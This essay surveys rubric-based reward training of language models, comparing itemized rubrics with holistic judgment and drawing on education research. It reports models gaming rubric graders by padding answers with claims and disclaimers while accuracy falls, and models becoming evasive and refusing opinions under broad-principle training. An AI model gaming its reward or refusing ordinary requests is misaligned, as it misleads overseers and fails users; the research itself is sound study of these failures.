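The starting point matters too. A policy that begins at (1, 1, 7), checking carefully but covering little, has a true value of 4.65. As training moves it toward the rubric's optimum, its true value rises to 5.20 at (3, 3, 3) and then falls to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a content recommender, where true value depends on advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but the recommender optimizes only the first two. Every other pair they tried as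 a proxy also led to a loss eventually.

In the table, the loss cannot exceed 18 percent because √c cannot go below zero. If the last term were log c instead, true value would fall without limit as checking approached zero. Some qualities of medical advice are closer to the log case. For example, an answer that recommends five times the prudent dose of bicarbonate is much more than 18 percent worse than one that recommends the prudent dose.

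Real training also stops short of complete optimization, and the policy brings habits from its earlier training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this. They treat the model as if it gave each quality an effective weight

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the quality is listed}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

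Here w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far behavior follows the reward instead of the designer's actual goal. They prove that with a fixed budget, an unlisted quality never gets more effort than it should and generally gets less. In the example, setting λ to one half and every weight to 1 leads to (4, 4, 1), with a true value of 5.00, so accuracy still gets some effort, but less than it should.

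The same arithmetic applies to a quality that the rubric lists but gives too little weight. If the rubric gives checking a tenth of the weight of the other two qualities and the policy follows the rubric completely, checking gets about 0.04 of the nine units, which is practically the same as leaving it out of the rubric.

### When an omitted quality survives

Wang and Huang chose axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny, but their proof also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for any other, which is much easier to dispute. A rubric that requires the right dose also rewards careful arithmetic, even if it doesn't mention arithmetic. Suppose that explanations in the earlier example earn points only up to the level of checking behind them, so the rubric scores √a plus the square root of the smaller of b and c. The best score then comes from (6, 1.5, 1.5). Checking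 drops by half but doesn't disappear, because a listed quality depends on it. Wang and Huang accept that omitted qualities can "free-ride" in this way, but add that some shortage remains unless their correlation with listed qualities is perfect.

A quality that uses no resources is also safe to omit. The proof of the omission theorem relies on taking resources away from the omitted attribute, but spelling a word correctly takes no more room than misspelling it. The policy therefore gains nothing from bad spelling when a rubric leaves spelling out.

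Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss also disappears if the machine has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model is similar but cruder, because it discourages every change in the policy's wording, including the improvements that training is meant to produce.

Language models can also write more, which the fixed budget rules out. A policy can add a paragraph for each listed item without cutting anything. The added length makes the response less concise and may make it less relevant, and each added claim is another chance for error.

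### Judges with and without the rubric

The decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found fits this pattern closely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric from the *RubricHub* collection, and separately on 19,806 science prompts. They used GRPO for five passes through the prompts, sampling sixteen answers per prompt and capping each at 2,000 tokens (word fragments). In each domain they trained once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping the other settings the same. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the majority of three frontier models on 92 percent of criteria, so misread criteria can explain only part of the decline.

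The three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then compared answers from before and after the medical training on 500 prompts. They chose the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but the original model's answer on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, they switched from the trained model to the original without the rubric.

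The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when the same models answered questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
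| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. All three judges agreed on whether completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality each rose or fell. When the judge had no rubric, the science model trained with the strong judge did best against its original version, but it still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons.

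These judges had a standard of their own, though. Their instructions told them to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who wanted a thorough reference text might weigh the same two answers differently. The team checked the judges against medical and science experts on individual criteria, which doesn't show that doctors would share the judges' overall preferences.

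### Merits and faults

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria attached to 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, to find out what the rubrics had been rewarding. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, while absence criteria penalize a fault, such as a false statement or an invented detail. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often the medical model met criteria of that type before and after training with the strong judge.

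| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
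| Contains no incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Observes a prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Nearly half the rubric weight is on specific claims, such as that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A criterion like this protects the accuracy of that one claim, but not of anything else the answer asserts.

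Safety disclaimers increased the most of any type, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. Yet judges without the rubric rated the model's answers as slightly less safe than before training. The rubrics represented safety largely through items such as advising the user to see a doctor, and the model learned to give that advice. Whoever wrote these items may have believed they covered safety.

The prohibitions fit poorly with a strict version of the omission argument, because they were in the rubric and the model still broke them more often after training. The argument still holds if a small weight has the same effect as an omission, as in the example where checking kept 0.04 of nine units.

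Rubric writers have a practical reason for favoring merits. They can read the merits of a good answer off the page, but that answer doesn't show them the faults other answers might have, which have no natural limit. As Mahmoud and colleagues put it, listing the facts and disclaimers an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading, bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false. *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for finance and law, gives "The response discusses IRC Section 355" as an example of a negative criterion, for a question to which that part of the US tax code is irrelevant. To write that criterion, an expert has to guess which irrelevant section a model will bring up.

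A developer can instruct a model to write only criteria that penalize faults, and *RubricHub* includes a prompt that does this. Every criterion must have a negative weight and be specific to the question. But the model works from a reference answer, so many of the resulting faults are omissions, such as leaving out the reference's safety notes or being less complete than the reference. A policy avoids a fault like this by adding another sentence. The only fault in the bicarbonate rubric, not mentioning the risk of rapid overcorrection, was of this kind.

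General prohibitions avoid the guessing problem but create others. To apply "contains no medically incorrect statements", the judge has to check every claim in the answer, while for a presence criterion it only has to find one. The judge also marks the item as simply met or unmet, so once an answer has lost the point for one error, further errors bring no extra penalty on that item.

### Whether omission caused the decline

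Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence on the cause is correlational. They followed the same prompts through eight stages of training and compared each prompt's results at each stage with that prompt's average. This removes differences in difficulty between prompts, which would otherwise hide the pattern because hard prompts produce both low rubric scores and many errors. When a prompt's answers met more presence criteria than usual, they also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and make more false claims (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had no relation to length.

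Meeting presence criteria also had no relation to the *share* of claims that were false (−0.01). The longer answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The judges scored factual correctness by the number of errors, giving 5 for one or two and 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long would get a lower mark even if it were just as reliable per sentence. A patient still has more false statements to act on, but the drop in factual correctness scores doesn't show that the policy became worse at telling true claims from false ones.

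HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are better balanced, with 76.1 percent of their weight on presence and 22.5 percent on absence. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their existing models on HealthBench rather than training a new one on its rubrics. The declines were smaller than on the original prompts, and judges with and without the rubric agreed on 58.5 percent of prompts, up from 27.8 percent. The team regards the smaller effects as consistent with the better balance. Balance could explain the closer agreement, but not why ratings given without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points overall, because HealthBench's criteria affected neither the training nor those ratings. The difference more likely lies in the questions, since the trained model's answers to them were only 1.7 times as long as before training, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts. By the physicians' criteria, the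 trained model improved, from 0.21 to 0.32 on a scale that ends at 1.

Each configuration also had only one training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The team's confidence intervals therefore reflect variation from the choice of test prompts, but not from luck in training. Later work makes luck an unlikely explanation for the medical result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different judge. Rubric coverage rose from 22.6 to 35.7 percent, answers grew almost fourfold, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct fell from 46.6 to 25.5 percent. Compared with the original model, the trained one won only 3.1 percent of the time, though the judge had the same instructions as in the earlier study. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal in medicine across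 three seeds with another small model.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested testing the cause directly, for example by changing the weights of different types of criteria and adding targeted negative ones. Ryu and colleagues have since tried versions of both. They added two general criteria to every medical rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim be correct. The trained model's win rate rose only from 3.1 to 4.3 percent. Raising the weights of the absence criteria brought it to 8.5 percent. If omission had been the only problem, adding the criteria should have helped far more. Two yes-or-no items among dozens may carry too little weight to matter, or the problem may lie in adding up separate scores, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues.

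An incomplete rubric doesn't always make a model worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's, but they disagreed sharply about science. Rubrics for stories and essays surely leave out as much as medical ones do. The difference may be that extra material often improves a piece of writing, but makes it harder for someone asking about a baby's fever to find the advice that matters.

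## The case for general principles and whole-response judgment

Training may erode the qualities a rubric omits, and some assessment researchers and AI developers doubt that any rubric could be long enough to prevent this. They think certain values change when someone breaks them into items, as when "be kind" becomes "include a sympathetic phrase". They would rather have a judge read the whole answer and evaluate it using broad principles.

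This view combines two proposals, and someone could accept one without the other. The first is to use a broad standard ("do what is best for humanity") rather than a narrow one ("do not express a desire for power"). The second is to judge the whole answer rather than one item at a time. Anthropic's argument in its constitution for Claude is mostly about the first, and Sadler's argument about student essays is mostly about the second.

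### Strong on every criterion, poor as a whole

*Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) compares two ways of marking university work. In analytic grading, the marker judges the work on each preset criterion separately and combines the results by a rule. In holistic grading, the marker forms a view of the whole work and then explains it using whatever criteria turned out to matter. Sadler argues that many works would get different grades under the two methods even if markers never made a mistake.

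In an invented example, students have to answer the question "Did the printing press cause the Reformation?" The rubric has six criteria: a clear thesis, evidence for each claim, discussion of an opposing view, logical order, correct references and correct grammar. One essay opens with the thesis that printing was very important to the Reformation. It gives well-sourced figures on the spread of presses, describes Luther's pamphlets, and spends a paragraph on historians who stress political causes. The order is logical, and the references and grammar are correct, so the essay meets all six criteria. But it never considers whether the Reformation could have happened without the press, which was the point of the question, and the opposing view has no effect on its conclusion.

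The teacher could add a seventh criterion, "answers the question as set". Sadler's paper suggests two reasons why this wouldn't solve the problem. First, any list includes only some of the possible criteria. Published lists for essays usually have 6 to 12, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and thought the collection could be extended. The next weak essay may fail on a criterion the teacher's list leaves out. Second, a marker can tell whether an essay answers its question only by reading it as a whole. The new criterion therefore brings back whole-response judgment, but good grammar and tidy references can outweigh it because it is only one of seven.

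Sadler argues that preset criteria and a rule for combining them cannot produce a fully valid grade for every work. He calls this underlying fault indeterminacy, and adding detail doesn't fix it as it would fix vagueness. Under his demanding test, a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding work that falls short on at least one of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but still not very good.

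The bicarbonate rubric fails the second half of this test. Suppose an answer recommends 150 mEq over the first four hours, explains why the first correction is partial, and warns about overcorrection, but then works through the formula and ends, "so give him 780 mEq now." A judge that marks the four items literally would give this answer all 15 points, even though it contradicts itself about the dose.

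What the items miss here is how they relate to one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and any of these might matter to quality. A weighted sum ignores them all. Even the simplest correction needs an extra weight v for each pair:

$$R=\sum_i w_i\,g_i+\sum_{i<j}v_{ij}\,g_i\,g_j$$

The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined had about 26 criteria per prompt, so this formula would require about 325 additional weights for each. Sadler doubts that more elaborate rules would be practical. He thinks a skilled reader can account for interactions between criteria when judging a work as a whole.

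Sadler developed these observations in conversations with academics. He claims only that such discrepancies occur and doesn't estimate how often. The frequency matters to a teacher, since a rubric that misjudges one essay in a thousand is a good rubric. It matters less in training, because once a policy has found an easy way to get full marks, each update makes the policy more likely to use it. Sadler also excludes from his argument tasks whose criteria fully define quality, such as a technical solution judged on whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases.

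His claim that some qualities may be impossible to put into words is harder to test. He bases it on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through shared experience rather than written rules. But a better-designed checklist may still capture a value that a simple one can't. Independence of judgment seemed impossible to put into words until Gaebler and colleagues found a counterfactual way to score sycophancy.

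### What readers value and what rubrics list

Many analytic writing rubrics descend from *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, which Diederich, French and Carlton published in 1961. Vanguri, in *What Scoring Rubrics Teach Students (and Teachers) About Style*, describes the study. Fifty-three readers from six fields, including law, business and English, graded 300 essays by first-year college students. The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories and settled on five factors to represent what the readers had responded to:

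- Ideas: relevance, clarity, development and persuasiveness.
- Form: organization, coherence and analysis, along with spelling.
- Flavor: style, interest, originality and sincerity.
- Mechanics: punctuation, grammar and sentence structure.
- Wording: choice of words, clichés and jargon.

The team thought objective tests could measure mechanics and wording well enough for practical purposes, but they saw no way at the time to measure ideas, form or flavor reliably, with either objective tests or essays. Teachers who adopted these categories were therefore scoring three qualities that the team did not know how to measure reliably.

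In Vanguri's collection of 120 rubrics from American writing teachers, only 23 used the word "style", though others may have covered it under different names. All but one of the 23 placed it in the bottom half of their criteria, and together they gave it seven main meanings, from eloquence to correct documentation. One rubric graded style and readability almost entirely by counting faults, with an A for writing that was "essentially error-free" and an F for errors bad enough to hide the ideas, so a student could earn the top grade for style by proofreading.

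Broad's *What We Really Value* (2003) compares what readers say they value in student writing with what rubrics list. Broad concludes that traditional rubrics keep teachers "from telling the truth about what we believe" (quoted in Martins, *Scoring Rubrics and the Material Conditions of Our Relations with Students*, 2008). In Broad's account, rubrics arose to make assessment quick, simple and agreeable, not to describe good writing. Martins also recounts how Maja Wilson, a high school teacher, greatly enjoyed an essay that two widely used rubrics would have ranked very low. One teacher's enthusiasm doesn't prove the rubrics wrong, but it illustrates the opposite problem from the one in the Reformation essay. A policy trained on such rubrics would learn to avoid the kind of writing Wilson enjoyed.

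Diederich and colleagues' study also creates a difficulty for Broad's side. Its stated aim was to reveal differences of opinion in uncontrolled grading, and the three readers whose judgments most closely followed the flavor factor were all writers or editors. If readers differ this much, they share no single set of values that a rubric could misdescribe. Choosing whole-response judgment then means choosing a reader, which in AI feedback means choosing a particular model.

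### Judgment over rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. *Claude’s new constitution* says Anthropic came to believe that a model needs to understand why its developers want certain behavior to apply broad principles in new situations. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning, and Gaebler and colleagues later turned that document into 329 items.

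Askell and colleagues grant that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. They would use rules where errors are very serious, where a model's judgment may be too weak, or where lacking a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. Their document therefore includes a few absolute prohibitions. Elsewhere it mostly describes considerations for the model to weigh, and they hope Claude will understand these well enough to work out any sensible rule for itself.

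There are two reasons for this approach. The first is that people trust experienced professionals to use their judgment without a checklist, and the authors think Claude is capable enough to be treated similarly. The second is how training generalizes. Their example is the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", which usually does no harm, but sometimes a referral isn't what the person needs. If training rewards the referral even then, the model may come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person" it is talking to. It might then be evasive about tax, medicine or its own mistakes, which the rule didn't mention.

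The passage presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and gives no experiment. Rubric training has produced the outward behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy learned to add disclaimers without giving safer answers, but the team did not test whether it had become more self-protective on other subjects. The example is also a better argument against rules that fit their cases badly than against written criteria in general. A criterion could read "recommends professional help if this person would benefit from it", although the judge would then need the kind of judgment the rule was meant to replace.

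Principles of this kind also affect training through the judge. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said that a constitution matters more for creating and grading training data than for instructing the model directly. He described it as closer to a guide for raising a model than to a law the model obeys. Askell similarly told Valentine (2026) in October, as reported in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that the document explains Claude's position and what matters so that Claude can use good judgment in difficult cases.

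### Broad and narrow principles compared

Anthropic had directly tested the breadth of principles a few years earlier. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) wanted to discourage models from expressing five traits: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of their own. They generated questions likely to bring out each trait and had a model write two answers to each question. Another model, with 175 billion parameters, picked the better answer according to one principle drawn at random from a list. The team then trained a preference model (also called a reward model) to predict those picks.

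One preference model was trained on pairs of answers judged by narrow principles, four for each trait. A second was trained on the same questions and answer pairs, but these were judged by nine broad principles, such as choosing the answer that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. Only the principles differed, so any systematic difference in results must come from them. A third was trained using the broad principles on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

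Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions each, counting how often the models scored the harmless answer above the risky one. Models based on the narrow principles did a little better on average. Those based on the broad principles came close on several traits, but on self-identity they scored the harmless answer higher only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity.

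The narrow principles worked best for the traits they named, but the preference models trained on broad principles were better at judging ordinary harmfulness, which neither set of principles targeted. The broad-principle models beat the narrow-principle model on two tests. One had 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one, and the other had 438 pairs covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The broad-principle model with the wider set of questions also detected harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

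The team trained preference models with 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, and the broad principles worked well against the listed traits only at the largest size. Smaller models learned to recognize ordinary harmfulness from these principles but missed most of the subtler traits.

Kundu and colleagues used the preference models as rewards for training chat models. When the reward combined broad principles with human labels for helpfulness, crowdworkers found the model almost as harmless as one trained with Anthropic's earlier constitution, and it expressed much less interest in power or survival. When the reward used only the broad principles, the model became evasive after about 250 training steps and grew steadily less helpful. The researchers attribute this mainly to the missing helpfulness labels. Broad principles can also leave things out. All nine concerned the good of humanity, and none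 required the model to be useful to the person asking.

Both models trained on broad principles also stopped expressing views on almost anything. Given a statement about welcoming immigrants, one answered that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues, though none of the nine principles mentioned politics. Askell and colleagues worry that a narrow rule will give a model an unintended picture of itself, and here broad principles seem to have had a similar effect. The training questions may also have contributed, since they dealt with an AI's own desires and character.

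Later work has used these principles as a baseline. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) and *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) both compare other robot constitutions with the single rule "Do what is best for humanity" and with a nine-rule version. *SciFi-Benchmark* describes the single rule as very effective. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical procedure to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training a model on them. The 15 included both broad principles, such as putting humanity first, and narrower ones about cultural sensitivity.

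In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the judge compared whole answers in both conditions, so it didn't test itemized scoring. Rubric experiments from 2025 come closer to testing it, and their results support using detailed criteria. Gunjal and colleagues and Viswanathan and colleagues both got better policies when the judge had written criteria than when it rated answers without any. HealthBench, one of Gunjal and colleagues' tests, also scores answers by criteria, which gives rubric-trained policies an advantage, but Viswanathan and colleagues' win-rate tests don't. These results are stronger evidence against judging without specific guidance than against judging answers whole, because a judge that was given the rubric and gave one overall score did even better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. Both teams also used judges that are weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger judge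 might need less guidance.

### Consistency, hidden preferences and appeal

Universities adopted explicit criteria largely to correct the faults of judging work as a whole. *Mark My Words* quotes a 2006 British code of practice that recommends clear guidance on assessment to reduce inconsistent marking and perceptions of unfairness. Teachers interviewed in *Following the “Breadcrumbs” from Committee to Classroom* gave similar reasons. One said of the rubric, "This forces me to be more honest." Another described a colleague who took off a point for every grammatical error, a habit their college's new rubric was worded to stop.

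Sadler concedes much of this. Markers of whole essays tend to grade an average essay too harshly after a run of excellent ones, to let their opinion of a student affect the mark, and to become more lenient or severe as they go. Some are biased by race or gender. He replies that the same fallible people judge each criterion, so itemized marks should suffer from many of the same faults. He also notes that markers often agree on an essay's overall grade while disagreeing about the separate criteria. Some of that agreement may be only apparent, however, since many different combinations of marks add up to a middling total. Sadler doesn't think the weaknesses of preset criteria are enough to justify holistic marking, and he calls for new forms of it.

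A judge model avoids some of these faults. It doesn't get tired, and if it scores each answer in a fresh session, the previous answer can't affect the score. A polished style could still influence how it scores an answer's other qualities. In training, a steady preference like this is a more serious problem than inconsistency, because random errors largely cancel out.

Hidden preferences are therefore the more damaging objection. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, so it may favor the perspectives best represented there in ways that are hard to detect before release. Even a long constitution may not prevent this, as Gemma's sycophantic rankings in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment showed.

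Defenders of whole-response judgment can answer that itemized marks hide preferences too. Sadler describes markers who decide the total first, then divide points among the criteria to match it, a practice researchers had noted by 1963. The completed rubric misrepresents how the marker reached the grade. A judge model that scores all criteria in one pass could do something similar. Scoring each criterion in a separate session would make this harder, though a good or bad impression of the whole answer could still influence every mark.

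Researchers can uncover preferences behind whole judgments. Sodhi and colleagues did this by recovering rubrics, and Gaebler and colleagues did it by fitting weights, though both teams needed written criteria. A developer could therefore train on whole judgments and keep a rubric for checking what those judgments favor.

The remaining objection is that a judgment of the whole work is hard to contest. A student can dispute the comment "too little evidence" by pointing to the evidence, but has less to say to "it doesn't come together". Sadler replies that rubrics can make grades even harder to contest. If a teacher's real reason for a grade is a quality missing from the list, the teacher isn't allowed to mention it, and the student gets an explanation that isn't the true one. A holistic marker can give the real reason in whatever terms suit the essay.

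This reply is stronger for teachers than for judge models. A student can question a teacher about a grade, but a model asked to explain its score can give plausible reasons that had little to do with it. Developers also need a way to change the outcome. They can adjust a few weights in a rubric, but if the only instruction is "do what is best for humanity", there is no obvious part to adjust. Kundu and colleagues likewise concluded that detailed constitutions give finer control over particular harms.

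A long set of principles gives critics more to examine than a single sentence does. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany points out that Anthropic's document defines its terms, ranks its priorities and works through examples even where it has no clear-cut rules, though he thinks its transparency could have been more meaningful. Readers can dispute any of those choices, but they can't see from the text how a judge weighed the principles when it scored a particular answer.

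## What rubrics do to human learners, and whether it carries over to models

Teachers gave learners written criteria long before AI developers did, and they disagree about the results much as developers do. Some believe a rubric shows students what good work looks like, and others believe it teaches them to produce whatever earns points. Critics mostly rely on interviews, classroom observation and close readings of scoring guides, while defenders have experiments that compare students with and without a rubric.

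### Washback from state writing tests

Applied linguists call a test's influence on teaching and learning "washback". Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, defines it as the extent to which a test leads teachers and learners to do things they might not otherwise do. For example, learners practice parking if the driving test includes it. Washback can be good or bad.

George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, studied how writing tests affected teaching in Illinois, Kentucky, New York, Oregon and Texas. His team read the scoring guides and teaching materials and interviewed more than 350 people, including teachers and administrators from six districts in each state. The interviewers heard a lot about the five-paragraph essay, in which one paragraph introduces the topic, three make a point each, and the last sums up. Education Week (2001) describes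 the term as English teachers' shorthand for dry, methodical writing. *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) gives figures for four of the states.

| State | What the test required | Reported teaching the five-paragraph essay |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | An essay in 40 minutes, with no information about the topic | 72% |
| Texas | An essay in up to a day, with no information about the topic | Nearly 55% |
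| Kentucky | A portfolio on topics the students chose, built up over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts that came with the test | 5% |

The most important criterion in Illinois and Texas was "elaboration". The Texas guide defined it sensibly, as developing ideas clearly, logically and completely, but its examples set a much lower standard. For a prompt about whether all high school graduates should have to do a year of unpaid community service, the guide's example of a "fully elaborated" objection contains five supporting claims. Hillocks found evidence for only one of them, that the writer needs to work for "necessities", and that evidence was the $350 a month the writer pays for a Nissan 280 ZX and its insurance. The official comment on a top-scoring paper praises its "convincing evidence", although the student claims that the summer break is too short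 for students to forget what they have learned, then claims to know how easy it is to forget material over the summer.

Teachers concluded that adding material would raise the score. One supervisor told Hillocks about walking around during the exam and encouraging students to write more, which was illegal in Texas. An elementary school considered preparing kindergartners for the five-paragraph essay by teaching them to say they had three reasons for things.

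*Testing the Tests*, a review of Hillocks's book on the project, points out that the study's main strength is its comparison of states with very different tests. But the states also differed in time limits, prompts and consequences for schools, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the criteria. Hillocks says in a later research review, *Research in Writing, Secondary School, 1984-2003* (2006), that all the assessments used rubrics similar to those of a national test. That suggests the test conditions and sample papers mattered more than the rubrics' wording.

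Hillocks also relied on what people told him and did not observe lessons. In a review for the Japan Association for Language Teaching, Tim Newfields suggests that Hillocks's claim that tests determine teaching may be too simple, since teachers often resist change. Formulaic teaching can also appear without much pressure from a test. Hillocks describes a suburban high school with scores well above the state average. The final exam there had a multiple-choice question about which sentence of the last paragraph must contain the thesis.

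The tests also did some good. Students in the five states seemed to be writing far more than American students had about twenty years earlier. In Kentucky and Oregon, where students had time to revise, more than 80 percent of teachers stressed revision, compared with an average of 46 percent in the other three states.

Most teachers who gave an opinion approved of their state's test. In Texas, 61 percent of those interviewed thought the test supported a desirable writing program, and 24 percent thought it did not. Hillocks concludes that many teachers had adopted the state's standard of good writing. If he is right, the tests had changed what teachers valued as well as how they prepared students, though some teachers may already have liked that kind of writing.

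### Complying with the criteria

*Writing to the Rubric* (Mabry, 1999) argues that good writing demands individual expression, so standardized writing is not good writing. Mabry explains how rubrics narrow what students learn, in a passage that Kohn quotes in *The Trouble with Rubrics*. Scorers agree more easily about spelling and organization than about other qualities, so classrooms that use rubrics tend to favor those features. Mabry also cites research in which students who complied with a rubric tended to score higher but wrote "vacuous" prose. Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same in medical answers. Mabry's article is mainly an argument, and its finding about vacuous prose comes from other people's research, so the article is more useful for its explanation than as independent evidence.

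Harry Torrance makes a similar criticism of post-secondary education and training. In a 2007 article, reprinted in *Assessment as learning* (Torrance, 2008), he argues that explicit objectives, criteria and feedback can come to dominate learning, and that students then pursue "criteria compliance" instead. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) discusses this argument along with Sadler's and responds that several of the critics' claims rest mainly on anecdotes and personal experience. It says that researchers know little about the harm rubrics might do, not that the critics are wrong.

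Hillocks describes a study in which Dorothea Anagnostopoulos observed the problem directly in English classes at a Chicago school on probation for low test scores. The city's exam rewarded students for citing details from a novel, even irrelevant ones. Teachers predicted the exam question, supplied a thesis and had the class call out details to support it. One teacher asked how Boo Radley, a recluse in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, resembles the harmless bird of the title. After students listed his good deeds, the teacher congratulated them and said they would do well if that question came up. None of the questions asked in the class called for complex inferences about the characters or the book's themes. But this was a case study of a single school, and Hillocks notes that a researcher had seen very similar lessons twenty years earlier, with no reported threat of probation.

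### Experiments with instructional rubrics

Supporters of instructional rubrics, which students receive before they start work, think the criteria help students manage their own writing. ASCD's *The Writing Rubric* (2004) describes how this might work. Under a fourth grader's rubric, the first paragraph should introduce the person in an imaginary interview. She underlines that phrase in blue, then looks for the introduction in her draft and underlines it too. If she can't find it, she writes herself a reminder to add it. With practice, according to ASCD, she will internalize the standards and develop a habit of checking her own work.

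Goodrich Andrade (2001), in *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write*, tested a simpler version with 242 eighth graders in nine classes at two Californian schools. Students in some classes received a rubric before each of three essays, with less than forty minutes of explanation each time. Students in the other classes wrote the same essays without one. The results were mixed:

- On a persuasive essay (106 students), the rubric had no measurable effect, although it asked students to consider arguments against their own position.
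- On an essay about a journey (37 students), those with the rubric scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale.
- On the third essay (160 students), there was no overall effect. Girls with the rubric scored about 0.3 points lower than girls without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Many students were busy with graduation requirements during the third essay, which may have affected the result. Rubrics most clearly improved students' knowledge of the criteria. At one school, students without rubrics tended to say that teachers graded on spelling, punctuation and neatness. Those with rubrics also mentioned qualities such as word choice and voice, which nobody in the other group did. Many had learned the criteria but did not consistently produce better work.

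Andrade's later experiments, in which students also used rubrics to assess their own drafts, had better results. Jonsson and colleagues list effects of 0.66 to 0.99 standard deviations for elementary students in 2008 and 0.66 for middle school students in 2010. The elementary students used the colored-pencil method on nearly every criterion.

Jonsson and colleagues also summarize their own 2023 meta-analysis, which combined 54 comparisons from 21 studies. Students with rubrics performed 0.45 standard deviations better than those without. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with a rubric would do better than about 67 percent of students without one. In 12 studies that measured students before and after, those with rubrics improved by 0.38 standard deviations more. The effects on how students regulated their own learning (0.23) and on their confidence (0.18) were smaller and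 came from only a few studies, and the effect on self-regulation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Individual effects vary widely around the averages, from −0.25 to 1.62 among the 15 strongest studies. Jonsson and colleagues conclude that rubrics work best when a teacher explains them and when students write, get feedback or assess themselves, and then revise. But in their summary table, three of the six least successful studies had all of these features. In two of those three, the rubric described the form of a good science answer but not its scientific content. Fourth graders had to explain whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. Their rubric asked for science words, details, completeness and an answer that made sense, so a student could meet every item and still get the science wrong.

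### Scoring with the taught rubric

An improvement means more if the researchers measured it with criteria the students had not practiced. Goodrich Andrade and her assistants scored the essays with nearly the same rubrics they had given the students. The half-point gain therefore shows that the students' essays met those criteria better, but it doesn't show whether a reader who had never seen the rubrics would have preferred them.

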